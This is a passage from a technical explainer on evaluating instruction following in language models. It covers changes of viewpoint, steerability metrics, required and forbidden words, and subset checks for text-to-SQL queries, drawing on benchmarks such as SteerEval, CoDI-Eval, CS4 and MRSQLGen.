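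GPT-5's fall to 78.4% does not mean that it failed about a fifth of the altered prompts, because one failure in ten is enough to lose the whole case. If it had passed every prompt with a probability of 95.9%, independently of the others, it would have passed all ten in only

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66%

of cases. The real figure is higher, so its failures tended to fall on the same cases. Some requests were simply difficult for it in several versions.

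The reworded prompts and those with an added constraint test invariance, because the original requirement still applies and the program checks nothing else. A model that ignored the added constraint would pass. The prompts with a changed requirement come closer to a changed-instruction test, since the program checks the new value. But the old and new requirements can overlap. A 450-word reply, for example, satisfies both "at least 400 words" and "around 450 words". Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor IFEval++ assesses the content of the reply, so a blog post of the right length could pass without any useful advice about sleep.

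## Changing the viewpoint

Grammatical person, role and stance appear in a text in different ways, so each needs its own check. A program can do most of the checking for grammatical person, but role and stance usually need a human or language-model judge.

### Checks for person, role and stance

Suppose the council's press officer writes "We have postponed the reopening". After the instruction changes from "we" to "the council", the text should read "The council has postponed the reopening". A program can search the new announcement for "we", "us" and "our" outside quotations and should find none. If the announcement quotes the surveyor as saying "We found asbestos in the roof", that "we" is correct.

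*F-Actor* (2026), a study of speech models that can listen and talk at the same time, contains a prompt that states most of this relation. The model must replace one character's name and pronouns with "you" and "your", and leave the other characters and the events unchanged. "Karina was playing her music loudly and Yoseph did not enjoy it" should become "You were playing your music loudly and Yoseph did not enjoy it". A program can check that Karina's name is gone and Yoseph's remains. Researchers usually treat such rewriting as style transfer, according to *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), so relevant tests may appear under that name.

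Changing the grammatical person of a story should not change what the narrator knows. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which compares texts for possible copyright infringement, has a model classify person (first, second or third) separately from the narrator's knowledge (limited, multiple, omniscient or objective). If a user asks only for "I" to become "she" and the new version also reveals what the other characters are thinking, the model being tested has changed more than the user asked.

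To check the role, the checker has to work out who is speaking and whether that person could know what the text says. The role can also change by mistake partway through. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model mark whose perspective guides each passage of a chapter and where it shifts, without judging quality. A tester could use the same method to find the sentence where a patient's account turns into the doctor's.

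Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, measured stance by giving GPT-4 a statement and two opposing positions and asking which position the statement was more likely to support. They then calculated the percentage of statements that supported the requested position. This method makes the judge pick a side even when a letter merely lists both, so a tester should also allow the answer "neither". A sentiment classifier would be a poor substitute, since a letter can support the delay in a gloomy tone or oppose it in a cheerful one.

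### One case, two accounts

The following record is fictitious:

> A 58-year-old woman came to the clinic on 3 March after coughing for three weeks. The doctor heard crackling in her left lung, and an X-ray showed pneumonia. The doctor prescribed amoxicillin for seven days. The woman stopped taking it after four because she felt better. On 12 March she returned with a fever. She had feared lung cancer but never told the doctor.

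The source input asks for the doctor's account and the follow-up input for the patient's. Both contain the record and the same further instructions: write in the first person, include the dates, diagnosis and treatment, and add no facts. Suppose the model writes this for the doctor:

> On 3 March I saw a woman who had been coughing for three weeks. I heard crackling in her left lung, and an X-ray showed pneumonia. I prescribed amoxicillin for seven days. She felt better and stopped after four. On 12 March she came back with a fever.

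And this for the patient:

> I had been coughing for three weeks when I went to the clinic on 3 March. I was afraid it was lung cancer, though I never said so. The X-ray showed pneumonia, and the doctor gave me amoxicillin for ten days. I felt better after four and stopped. On 12 March I was back with a fever.

Counting pronouns would not reveal the change of role, because both accounts use "I". The checker has to see that "I" prescribes the drug in one account and takes it in the other. It then compares the facts:

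| Detail in the record | Doctor's account | Patient's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits on 3 and 12 March | Both dates | Both dates | Pass |
| Pneumonia | Included | Included | Pass |
| Length of the prescription | Seven days | Ten days | Fail |
| Crackling in the left lung | Included | Left out | Pass: the patient may not have known |
| Fear of cancer | Left out | Included | Pass: only the patient knew |

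The viewpoint moved as requested, but one fact did not survive. A score for overall similarity could easily miss this.

Checking each account against the record can also miss errors. If the doctor's account mentioned the fear of cancer, it would agree with the record even though only the patient knew about that fear. Before running the test, the tester should therefore list which facts both accounts must contain and which facts only one speaker knows.

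The record should be identical in both inputs, including its grammatical person, which can itself affect the reply. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreting ambiguous social situations sided with the narrator's version in 13 of 36 answers when the prompt was in the first person, compared with 7 of 36 in the third person. With so few answers, the gap could be chance. But *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) also found that some models rated distressing situations as less unpleasant and less unfair when the question was in the third person.

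### Swapping one stylistic attribute

In an early study, *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the basic design of changing one word in a prompt and keeping the rest. They wrote 288 prompts for GPT-3. One template was "Write a passage about love that makes the reader feel", followed by "angry", "fearful", "happy" or "sad". They also varied the subject and wording, mostly one at a time, and collected ten replies to each prompt.

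None of the prompts changed the grammatical person or the role. The property closest to stance is tone, which Lu and colleagues define as the author's attitude toward a topic. On a scale from −2 to 2, crowdworkers rated how well each reply fulfilled the request. The average rating was 1.58 for an optimistic tone, 1.23 for a sad one and −0.11 for a humorous one.

The results also depended on the subject. Passages about sunsets scored 1.77 when poetic and 0.07 when prosaic, but passages about writing a paper scored 1.33 and 1.23. A tester who tried only one subject could reach the wrong conclusion about the model's control of style.

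GPT-3 often confused style with subject. When the prompt asked for a passage that would make the reader angry, it sometimes wrote a passage about anger. A model could make the same mistake with viewpoint. If asked for a patient's account, it may write about how patients feel in the voice of an outside observer. A checker that looks for words like "pain" and "worried" would accept that answer.

The crowdworkers rated each reply separately, and their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, where 1 is perfect). Lu and colleagues also had no replies to the same prompts without the stylistic request. Happy passages about love scored 1.41, but GPT-3 might have written happily about love without being asked to.

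### Comparing steered and unsteered answers

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, made that missing comparison. They measured how far a prompt can move a model from its usual behaviour, using 32 dimensions of character and opinion. For each dimension, they had a set of statements that a person with the trait would or would not make. The procedure has three steps:

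1. The model says whether various statements are something it would say. This gives its baseline.
2. The researchers put one or more other statements from the same dimension into the system message as principles to follow.
3. The model answers the same kind of yes-or-no questions again.

Their steerability index for moving a model towards a trait is

γ = [W(p, p₊) − W(pₖ, p₊)] / W(p₊, p₋).

Here p describes the answers without steering and pₖ the answers with k statements in the system message. The extremes p₊ and p₋ describe a model whose answers always show the trait and one whose answers never do. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

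If a model gives agreeable answers 60% of the time without steering and 90% with it, the index is roughly 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The index could not have exceeded about 0.4, because the model was already agreeable 60% of the time. It therefore resembles the net effect in the earlier example about building proposals. The counterpart of the conversion rate would be 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%.

With a single steering statement, the average index towards a trait ranged from 0.05 for Granite 7B to 0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B. Models were usually easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. Llama 3 8B, for example, moved by 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them. A low value can reflect resistance to the prompt or a baseline with little room to move. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the design is now more interesting than the scores.

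The study is framed as a benchmark of steerability, but like a metamorphic test, it adds an instruction and compares the answers before and after. The political and ethical dimensions concern stance, while others, such as agreeableness, concern personality, which is related to viewpoint but distinct from it. A yes-or-no answer also shows only which opinions a model endorses, not whether it can write a whole text from a given viewpoint.

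*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measures steerability with a specific target text. The researchers showed people a headline and a goal headline, then gave them five attempts to prompt a model to turn the first into the second without using words from the goal. Other people judged whether the last attempt was closer to the goal than the first. The researchers found the models hard to steer, but this result depends on the users' prompting skill as well as on the model.

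### Overshoot and side effects

A model can respond to a changed instruction but go too far, or change other things as well. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures both problems in text rewriting by scoring texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't score viewpoint, but the method could include it.

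Each text is then a point in a space with four dimensions. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the user's goal and ẑ the model's output. The steering error is the distance from the output to the goal, |z* − ẑ|. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the requested direction (e∥) and a part at right angles to it (e⊥):

miscalibration = |e∥| / |z* − z₀|

orthogonality = |e⊥| / |ẑ − z₀|.

Miscalibration shows how far the model overshot or undershot, relative to the size of the requested change. Orthogonality shows how much of the actual movement was a side effect. Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal:

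| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Goal | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Output | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The model overshot the requested change of 0.3 by 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33. It also raised formality by 0.3. The text moved √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 in all, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Chang and colleagues gave each model 2,048 requests, made up of 64 texts with 32 goals each. Each request changed at most three of the four properties. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718. Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version, but size did little to reduce side effects.

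Some side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing. When prompted for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when the requested changes to difficulty and formality went in the same direction and 0.535 when they went in opposite directions. Telling a model not to change anything else did not solve the problem.

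Training helped more. The next table gives mean results for Llama 3.1 8B in a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, so the values are not comparable with those above. Lower is better in every column.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
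| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Before training, the model copied the original text in 13.2% of cases. A copy has no side effects, so low orthogonality alone does not show that the model followed the instruction. Similarly, a model that always returns the same text passes every invariance test. Training on the whole steering error ended the copying and greatly improved calibration, but it did not reduce side effects.

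When the viewpoint changes, the tester has to decide which other changes count as side effects. A patient's account may reasonably be less formal than a doctor's, but changing "we" to "the council" should barely affect reading difficulty or length.

Models can change a story's viewpoint without being told to. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examines how models rewrite personal stories. Models asked only to improve a story used more abstract nouns (an increase of 0.58 standard deviations) and fewer connecting words such as "because" (a decrease of 0.47), and they described events less directly. Asking them to preserve the writer's voice almost eliminated the loss of direct description, reducing the effect from −0.31 to −0.01. But the rewritten stories still looked back on events from a greater distance and explained less.

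### SteerEval

SteerEval, a benchmark that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tests whether control depends on how specific a request is. It has three domains (language features, sentiment and personality) and specifies each target at three levels:

| Domain | Level 1: what to express | Level 2: how to express it | Level 3: a concrete marker |
|---|---|---|---|
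| Language features | More redundancy | Rephrase a statement immediately | Use "(i.e.," |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Celebratory emphasis | Use "hooray" |
| Personality | Autonomy | Self-directed choice | Use "self-authored" |

The benchmark has eight such targets for each domain and level, 72 in all. Each target has 30 test questions, plus others for training and validation. A language model generated questions related to the target, then reworded them to avoid hinting at it. Without the rewording, a question that invited enthusiasm would make the tested model seem easier to control than it is.

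Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the models with a prompt, with a prompt and three examples, or by altering the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. A language-model judge scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the target concept (C), for following the question's instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

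H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

A reply that scores 4 each for instruction and fluency but 1 for the concept gets an overall score of 2, although its ordinary average is 3, so good prose cannot make up for ignoring the concept.

The next table gives the concept scores, averaged here over the three models. RePS is the strongest of the three activation methods overall.

| Domain and level | No steering | Prompt | Prompt with examples | RePS |
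|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language features, 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Language features, 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Language features, 3 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Sentiment, 1 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sentiment, 2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Sentiment, 3 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Personality, 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Personality, 2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Personality, 3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

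Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades at finer levels. This is clearly true of steering through activations, but not of prompts. A prompt without examples averaged 2.6 across the domains at level 1, 2.8 at level 2 and 2.7 at level 3, while RePS, which steers through activations, fell from 3.0 to 1.4.

Prompting also had fewer side effects. For level 1 personality targets in Gemma, the instruction score was 3.86 without steering, 3.83 with a prompt and 3.10 with RePS. But this score measures only whether the reply still does what the question requires. The judge does not compare the facts in the steered and unsteered replies, so SteerEval only partly tests whether steering preserves content.

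None of the three domains is about viewpoint. Sentiment is close to stance, but an enthusiastic reply can be for or against a proposal. Personality is close to role, but making a doctor more independent does not turn the doctor into a patient or change what the doctor knows. Most language features concern neither stance nor role.

The closest match to grammatical person is "Use 'we' or 'us' at least 5 times", which is part of an example in the prompt that generated the targets. Even if the benchmark includes such a constraint, the published scores are averages over eight targets, so they would not show how well models followed it.

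A tester could still use the three levels for viewpoint. The level 1 instruction would be to write from the patient's viewpoint, the level 2 instruction to include only what the patient saw, heard and felt, and the level 3 instruction to use "I" for the patient. Level 3 is the easiest to check, but it is the weakest evidence that the viewpoint has changed, because an account can use "I" for the patient and still describe the case as a doctor would.

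### Narrators in tests from 2026

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) comes closest to the example of the doctor and the patient. It examines how models distort real events when they retell them as stories, including distortions that measures of agreement with the source miss. Models must write a 200-word story from the perspective of one of twelve narrators, among them a perpetrator, a victim, a rescuer, a neighbour, a historian and a journalist. They must keep the events in order and not invent facts. The same models also write summaries with no assigned narrator.

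The study rotates the narrators and models across the articles so that each appears equally often. This balances the averages, but a changed-instruction test would send the same article to the same model with at least two narrators. The prompt also instructs the model to use the narrator's "voice and emotional tone", so changing the narrator changes both role and tone.

*From We to Me* (2026) describes a method for shifting stories between an individualist and a collectivist outlook. Despite the title, this is closer to changing stance than changing grammatical person. The study measures both the shift and the similarity to the original story. With a GPT model, its method outperformed a plain prompt by 15% and preserved 36% more similarity. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek shifted stories towards collectivism about as well as the new method did, but lost more of the original content.

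A tester also has to check the viewpoint of the original stories. In this study, GPT-4o judged nine of the stories in the collectivist set to be already closer to the individualist end. A model could return those stories unchanged and appear to have made them individualist.

### Stereotyped roles

Even if a judge can tell the patient's account from the doctor's, the patient's account may not resemble what a real patient would write. The model may have produced a stereotype, such as a frightened patient who understands nothing or a doctor who speaks only in technical terms. Stereotyped accounts could score better than faithful ones because they make the speaker easy to recognise.

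Some evidence supports this concern. Miehling and colleagues report that Liu, Diab and Fried found models harder to steer towards personas with unlikely combinations of traits. A model may therefore respond more like a typical member of a group even when the prompt describes an atypical one.

Miehling and colleagues give a similar example. They told Llama 3 8B to follow the principle "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness" and asked whether it often started arguments. It replied that it loved to "stir the pot". But a person who ignores others' needs might well avoid arguments. One reply does not show how common such exaggeration is, and Miehling and colleagues list caricature among the effects they did not study.

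Testers can answer part of the objection by limiting their claims. A changed-instruction test measures whether the user can change the role, which may be all someone writing a training exercise needs. It does not show what real patients think, so a hospital could not use the accounts in place of a patient survey.

Testers can also check for the stereotype directly. Miehling and colleagues suggest using more varied descriptions of a persona. For example, a tester could ask for one account from a patient who is a retired nurse and stayed calm throughout, and another from a patient who had never been ill before and was terrified. If both accounts sound terrified, the word "patient" influences the reply more than the description does. A model that passes can at least depart from the stereotype when the prompt requires it.

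The check for content preservation also helps. If the record doesn't mention confusion and the patient's account includes "I didn't understand a word the doctor said", the model has invented a fact. But this check misses a stereotype that comes only from emphasis. An account could state every fact correctly and still be mostly about the patient's fear.

The best evidence that a viewpoint is faithful would be a comparison with accounts by people who have been in that role. Patients' viewpoints differ, so the tester would need accounts from many patients and would have to compare their range with the model's. If 50 patients described similar illnesses in very different ways and 50 accounts by the model were nearly alike, the model would be reproducing a generic patient, even if each account seemed plausible by itself.

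## Changing what the answer must include or leave out

An inclusion constraint can require a word, require a topic, forbid something, or add a condition that narrows the answer. Each needs a different check, as these additions to "Summarise the minutes" show:

| Type | Added instruction | What the tester has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Required word | "Use the word 'asbestos'." | The word appears |
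| Required topic | "Give the reason for the delay." | The summary explains the reason, in whatever words |
| Exclusion | "Leave out the reason for the delay." | No wording of the reason appears |
| Narrowing condition | "Cover only decisions that cost money." | Every decision in the summary cost money, and none that did is missing |

### What string matching can and can't check

The earlier search for "cost" is an example of string matching, in which a program looks for an exact sequence of letters. This suits a required word because the instruction is about the word itself. It is much less reliable for the other types. Suppose a program searches for "asbestos" in these replies:

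| Instruction | Reply | Program's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the reason | "Hazardous fibres in the roof have delayed the reopening." | Fail | Pass |
| Give the reason | "The delay has nothing to do with asbestos." | Pass | Fail |
| Leave out the reason | "Hazardous fibres in the roof have delayed the reopening." | Pass | Fail |
| Use the word "asbestos" | "Asbestos. The library will reopen in September." | Pass | Pass, but the word serves no purpose |

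A longer list of synonyms would fix the errors in the first and third rows but not the second, where the reply contains the word but denies the fact. In the last row, the model did what the user literally asked, and only a check on the quality of the text would reveal the problem. With a narrowing condition, there may be no word to search for.

How to check an exclusion depends on whether the user wants to avoid a word or a subject. String matching can check a ban on the word "asbestos" fairly well if the program also looks for related forms, but it can't check a ban on revealing why the library is closed.

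### CoDI-Eval

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) checked for words with string matching and for topics with a classifier. Their benchmark, CoDI-Eval, also covers sentiment, length, combinations of sentiment and topic, and avoiding offensive language.

Its 1,000 keyword instructions require certain words, forbid them, or ask for one of two words. The checking program first reduces every word to its dictionary form, so "libraries" counts as "library". Another 1,000 instructions ask for one of 18 topics, and a text passes if a classifier scores it above 0.5 for that topic. On 200 replies by GPT-3.5, the classifier's result matched a human's judgment 98.5% of the time. But about 95% of GPT-3.5's replies were on topic, so a checker that accepted everything would have done nearly as well.

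All 17 models scored higher on topics than on keywords. GPT-4 scored 93.5% on topics and 86.2% on keywords, and Llama 2 13B Chat scored 91.4% and 68.3%. The gap may exist because a model can write about sport in many ways but can include a given word only by using that word. The models are from 2023, so the scores are out of date.

The benchmark's more lasting idea is to express the same constraint in many ways. For most tasks, the researchers wrote 20 instructions by hand, had GPT-3.5 expand them to 100, and then had it rewrite them repeatedly in different styles, such as concise or verbose. For sentiments and topics, the rewriting could also change the part of speech, such as from "happy" to "happiness". This produced about 55 instructions for each topic, all of which should have the same effect.

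CoDI-Eval reports only average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model meets a constraint in one wording and misses it in another. A tester could check this by grouping the replies by topic. Replacing the topic within one wording would produce a changed-instruction test, because the same classifier can check that the new topic is present and the old one is gone. However, there would be no content to preserve, because the prompt supplies no material and contains the instruction "generate whatever you want".

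### CS4

To measure creativity in story writing, *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) increases the number of constraints a story must meet. A model's training data may include many good stories about a dragon, but it is unlikely to include one that meets dozens of specific requirements, so the model has to come up with something new.

GPT-4 produced the constraints in two ways:

- From an idea: GPT-4 received a one-sentence idea for a realistic story, such as a couple struggling to stay together as they age, and wrote a list of requirements. One was that the story take place in a small coastal town, and another that it include a 40th anniversary.
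- From a story: GPT-4 received a story by a human writer and listed 39 requirements that could have led to it. This makes contradictions unlikely, because a story that meets the requirements already exists.

In both cases, GPT-4 had to write requirements that couldn't be split into smaller ones. For the second method, it also had to avoid using names or following the order of the plot. In an early version, it had turned each sentence of the story into a requirement, so a model could have rebuilt the story by turning the requirements back into sentences.

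Each method covers 50 ideas. Each idea has five prompts, with 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints, and each longer list includes the shorter ones. GPT-4 also wrote a base story for each idea without seeing the constraints, and the tested model had to revise that story to meet the constraints in about 500 words. GPT-3.5 then judged which constraints the new story met and how coherent it was.

The next table shows a combined score for constraints taken from stories. The score is the share of constraints met multiplied by coherence, which runs from 0 to 1. The scores for 7 constraints are the published scores for 39 constraints plus the published drop.

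| Model | 7 constraints | 39 constraints | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.37 | 843 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.47 | 657 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.67 | 0.37 | 513 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.63 | 0.48 | 488 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.55 | 0.33 | 572 |
| OLMo 7B Base | 0.38 | 0.20 | 531 |

Gemma ranked fourth with 7 constraints and first with 39, so a test with only a few constraints would have ordered the models differently. OLMo Instruct fell furthest, even though it largely ignored the length limit, which gave it more room for the required events.

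When the number of constraints rose from 7 to 23, Llama 2's stories stayed about as coherent but met 25% fewer constraints. A model can also meet the constraints but lose coherence. Atmakuru and colleagues give an example with two constraints, that the main character enjoys reading at home and that something surprising happens at a school. The text "John enjoys reading at home. Then, something surprising happened at school!" meets both but is barely a story. In the OLMo models' stories, the constraints that all three versions met were usually specific events or matters of style, which a model can copy from the prompt. All three failed when a constraint involved obscure knowledge or the interaction of several characters or plot lines.

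CS4 compares related prompts, but it isn't presented as metamorphic testing, and each step adds eight constraints at once. If the share of constraints satisfied falls, the model may have dropped earlier constraints to satisfy the new ones, or the new ones may be harder. The kinds of constraint may well change as the lists grow, because GPT-4 could switch to stylistic constraints when it had no more plot constraints to add. A tester could separate these explanations by scoring the first seven constraints at every level, since they should still hold when the prompt contains 39. Scoring the base story as well would show how many constraints it met by chance.

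### Adding more required words

More recent work uses many more constraints. IFScale, a benchmark that Jaroslawicz and colleagues published in 2025, requires a model to include between 10 and 500 keywords in one text. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest of the 20 models stayed stable up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply.

*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored 5,993 of these texts, from 24 model configurations. With 500 keywords, compliance ranged from 7% to 69%, so even the best configuration left out over 150 of them. The rescoring excluded 52 texts in which the model had pasted in the keyword list, although string matching alone would have accepted them.

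Added instructions can also conflict with one another. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested prompts with up to ten instructions and found that such conflict was an important reason why performance fell as the number of instructions grew. A tester should therefore not add "Mention the cost" to a prompt that already includes "Leave out all figures".

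### Forbidding words

In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), when the prompt had only one constraint, GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time and avoided forbidden ones 95% of the time. Exclusion therefore looks almost as easy as inclusion, but the 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the forbidden words would have appeared anyway.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured exactly that. The study used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is …", and gave each to the small model Qwen2.5-7B with and without the instruction not to use that word. Let P₀ be the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing forbids it. Over 40,000 replies to the prompts with the ban, the probability p of a violation roughly followed

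p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀)).

By this estimate, the model uses a forbidden word about 5% of the time if it would otherwise almost never use it, 17% if it would use it half the time, and 45% if it would almost always use it. A test that forbids unlikely words will therefore make the model seem far better at following instructions than one that forbids likely words.

Sometimes banning a word made the model more likely to use it. Among the prompts with P₀ below 0.2, the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word in 62 of about 1,000 cases, and in those cases the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Evidently, naming a word can prompt a model to use it. Rana argues that this explains only a minority of the failures, and that in most of them the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

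The design is close to an ideal changed-instruction test, because the two prompts differ in one sentence. But it is unusually harsh, since the model must reply with exactly one word and the correct word is forbidden. It often has no good alternative, whereas a model summarising council minutes can nearly always rephrase. The results also come from a single small model.

#### Forbidden words in the game of Taboo

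In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using any of the forbidden words on a card, and the others try to guess it. The forbidden words have to disappear while the meaning stays, so the game tests compliance and content preservation together. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models play it in Italian with 194 cards. The table shows how often the descriptions obeyed the rules:

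| Model | Forbidden words not mentioned in the prompt | Forbidden words listed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |

With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4%. It no longer used any forbidden word exactly as written on the card, and its remaining errors were words from the same root, which the prompt also prohibited. A checker that searched only for exact matches would have given it a perfect score. Candussio and colleagues caught related forms by reducing words to their dictionary forms and stems.

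The first column also shows that when a user removes the ban, a quarter to a third of the descriptions still contain none of the forbidden words, so a relation that required those words to return would be too strict.

To test whether the descriptions were still useful, the researchers gave them to two language models and measured how often the target was among each model's ten most likely guesses. The rate stayed broadly stable across the methods of enforcing the ban, but it never exceeded 25%, or 10% with the stricter model. With rates this low, the test could easily fail to detect a real loss of information.

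### Narrowing a database question

For narrowing conditions, there is one application where a program can check the relation exactly. Text-to-SQL systems translate a user's question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the database then returns the matching rows. If the user adds a condition, every row in the new result should also be in the old one. With D for the rows of the database, C for the original condition and N for the new one, the relation is

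{r ∈ D : C(r) and N(r)} ⊆ {r ∈ D : C(r)}.

Take a fictitious table of five building proposals:

| Proposal | District | Cost (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Library | North | 2 |
| School | North | 5 |
| Clinic | South | 3 |
| Pool | South | 8 |
| Park | South | 1 |

The source input is "Which proposals are in the South district?", and the correct result is Clinic, Pool and Park. The follow-up input is "Which proposals in the South district cost over £2 million?" Four systems might respond like this:

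| What the follow-up query does | Result | Subset of the source result? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies both conditions | Clinic, Pool | Yes |
| Joins the conditions with "or" instead of "and" | School, Clinic, Pool, Park | No, because of the school |
| Ignores the new condition | Clinic, Pool, Park | Yes |
| Compares the cost with the text "2 million" and matches nothing | (empty) | Yes |

The relation detects the second system's failure without anyone knowing the correct answer. But it misses the third system's failure, because every set is a subset of itself, and that is the failure a test of control should find. It also misses the fourth system's failure, because an empty result is a subset of every set.

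The tester can close both gaps by also asking the opposite question, "Which proposals in the South district cost £2 million or less?" If the database records a cost for every proposal, the two narrowed results should have no row in common and together make up the original result. The correct answers, Clinic and Pool for one question and Park for the other, meet this requirement. A system that ignores the condition fails because it returns all three proposals both times, so the results overlap, and a system that returns nothing both times fails because all three are missing.

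### Where the subset rule fails

The rule holds for questions that ask for all the rows meeting a condition. For many other questions, a correct system would violate it:

| Request about the South district | Original result | Result with "over £2 million" | What the tester can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the proposals | Clinic, Pool, Park | Clinic, Pool | A subset |
| Count the proposals | 3 | 2 | The number must not rise |
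| Give the average cost | £4 million | £5.5 million | Nothing in general |
| List the two cheapest proposals | Park, Clinic | Clinic, Pool | Nothing about subsets |

For counts, the relation is that adding a condition can never increase the result. An average can rise or fall, depending on which rows the condition removes. In the last row, the park no longer qualifies and the pool takes its place on the list. The same happens with any "top five" request, because the database applies the condition before it cuts the list to five.

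Adding a condition inside a negation can even enlarge the result. No district fits the question "Which districts have no proposals?", but if the user asks for districts with no proposals over £6 million, the answer is North. The results may also differ in form. If the second query adds a cost column, none of its rows will match the original rows exactly, even if the proposals are right. The tester should therefore specify the columns or compare only the names.

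The "top five" problem also occurs in a similar form with summaries. A 100-word summary of the whole meeting may leave out the surveyor's name, while a 100-word summary of the library decision alone has room for it. The narrower summary then contains something the broader one doesn't, so a tester can apply the subset rule to complete lists but not to summaries of limited length.

### MRSQLGen

In *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built these relations into MRSQLGen, a tool that looks for wrong queries while a text-to-SQL system is in use. They first studied 3,968 incorrect queries from two models. Of these, 78% ran without an error message but did not answer the user's question, so the user might never notice the mistake.

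The tool works as follows:

1. The model under test writes a query for the user's question.
2. MRSQLGen searches a collection of past errors for similar cases, to predict what might be wrong with the query.
3. A second model rewrites the question using rules that target those errors. There are 26 rules in total.
4. The model under test writes a query for each rewritten question, and MRSQLGen runs all the queries on the same database.
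5. Each rewritten question has an expected relation to the original result, such as equivalence, subset or superset. If more than 80% of these relations fail, MRSQLGen reports the original query as wrong.

In their main example, a user asks for all customers who placed orders in 2024. The model's query looks for orders whose date is exactly "2024", but the database stores full dates, so the result is empty. MRSQLGen compares it with the results of three other questions:

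| Rewritten question | Result | Required relation to the original result | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in May 2024 | Bob, Charlie | Subset | No |
| Orders from 2023 to 2024 | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | Superset | Yes |
| Orders in 2024, with a request to work step by step | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana | Equal | No |

The superset relation holds only because the original result is empty. With only these three questions, two of the three relations fail. This is below the 80% threshold, so the tool would need more variants to report this error.

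Only one of the four categories of rules changes what the user asks for. It alters comparisons, sorting directions or time limits, for example by changing products "above 100" to products "below 100". The other three break a question into steps, spell out what it leaves implicit, or add a warning about a likely error, none of which should affect the result. The tool relies on these three categories for suspected errors in row limits and totals, where the subset rule is unsafe.

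#### Results

Lin and colleagues tested MRSQLGen on two sets of questions with known answers, Spider and the more complex BIRD. Precision is the share of flagged queries that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong queries that the tool flagged.

| Model under test | Spider: precision | Spider: recall | BIRD: precision | BIRD: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 56% | 70% | 69% |
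| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 69% | 80% | 71% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 69% | 97% | 91% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 16B | 48% | 88% | 82% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 65% | 75% | 70% | 82% |

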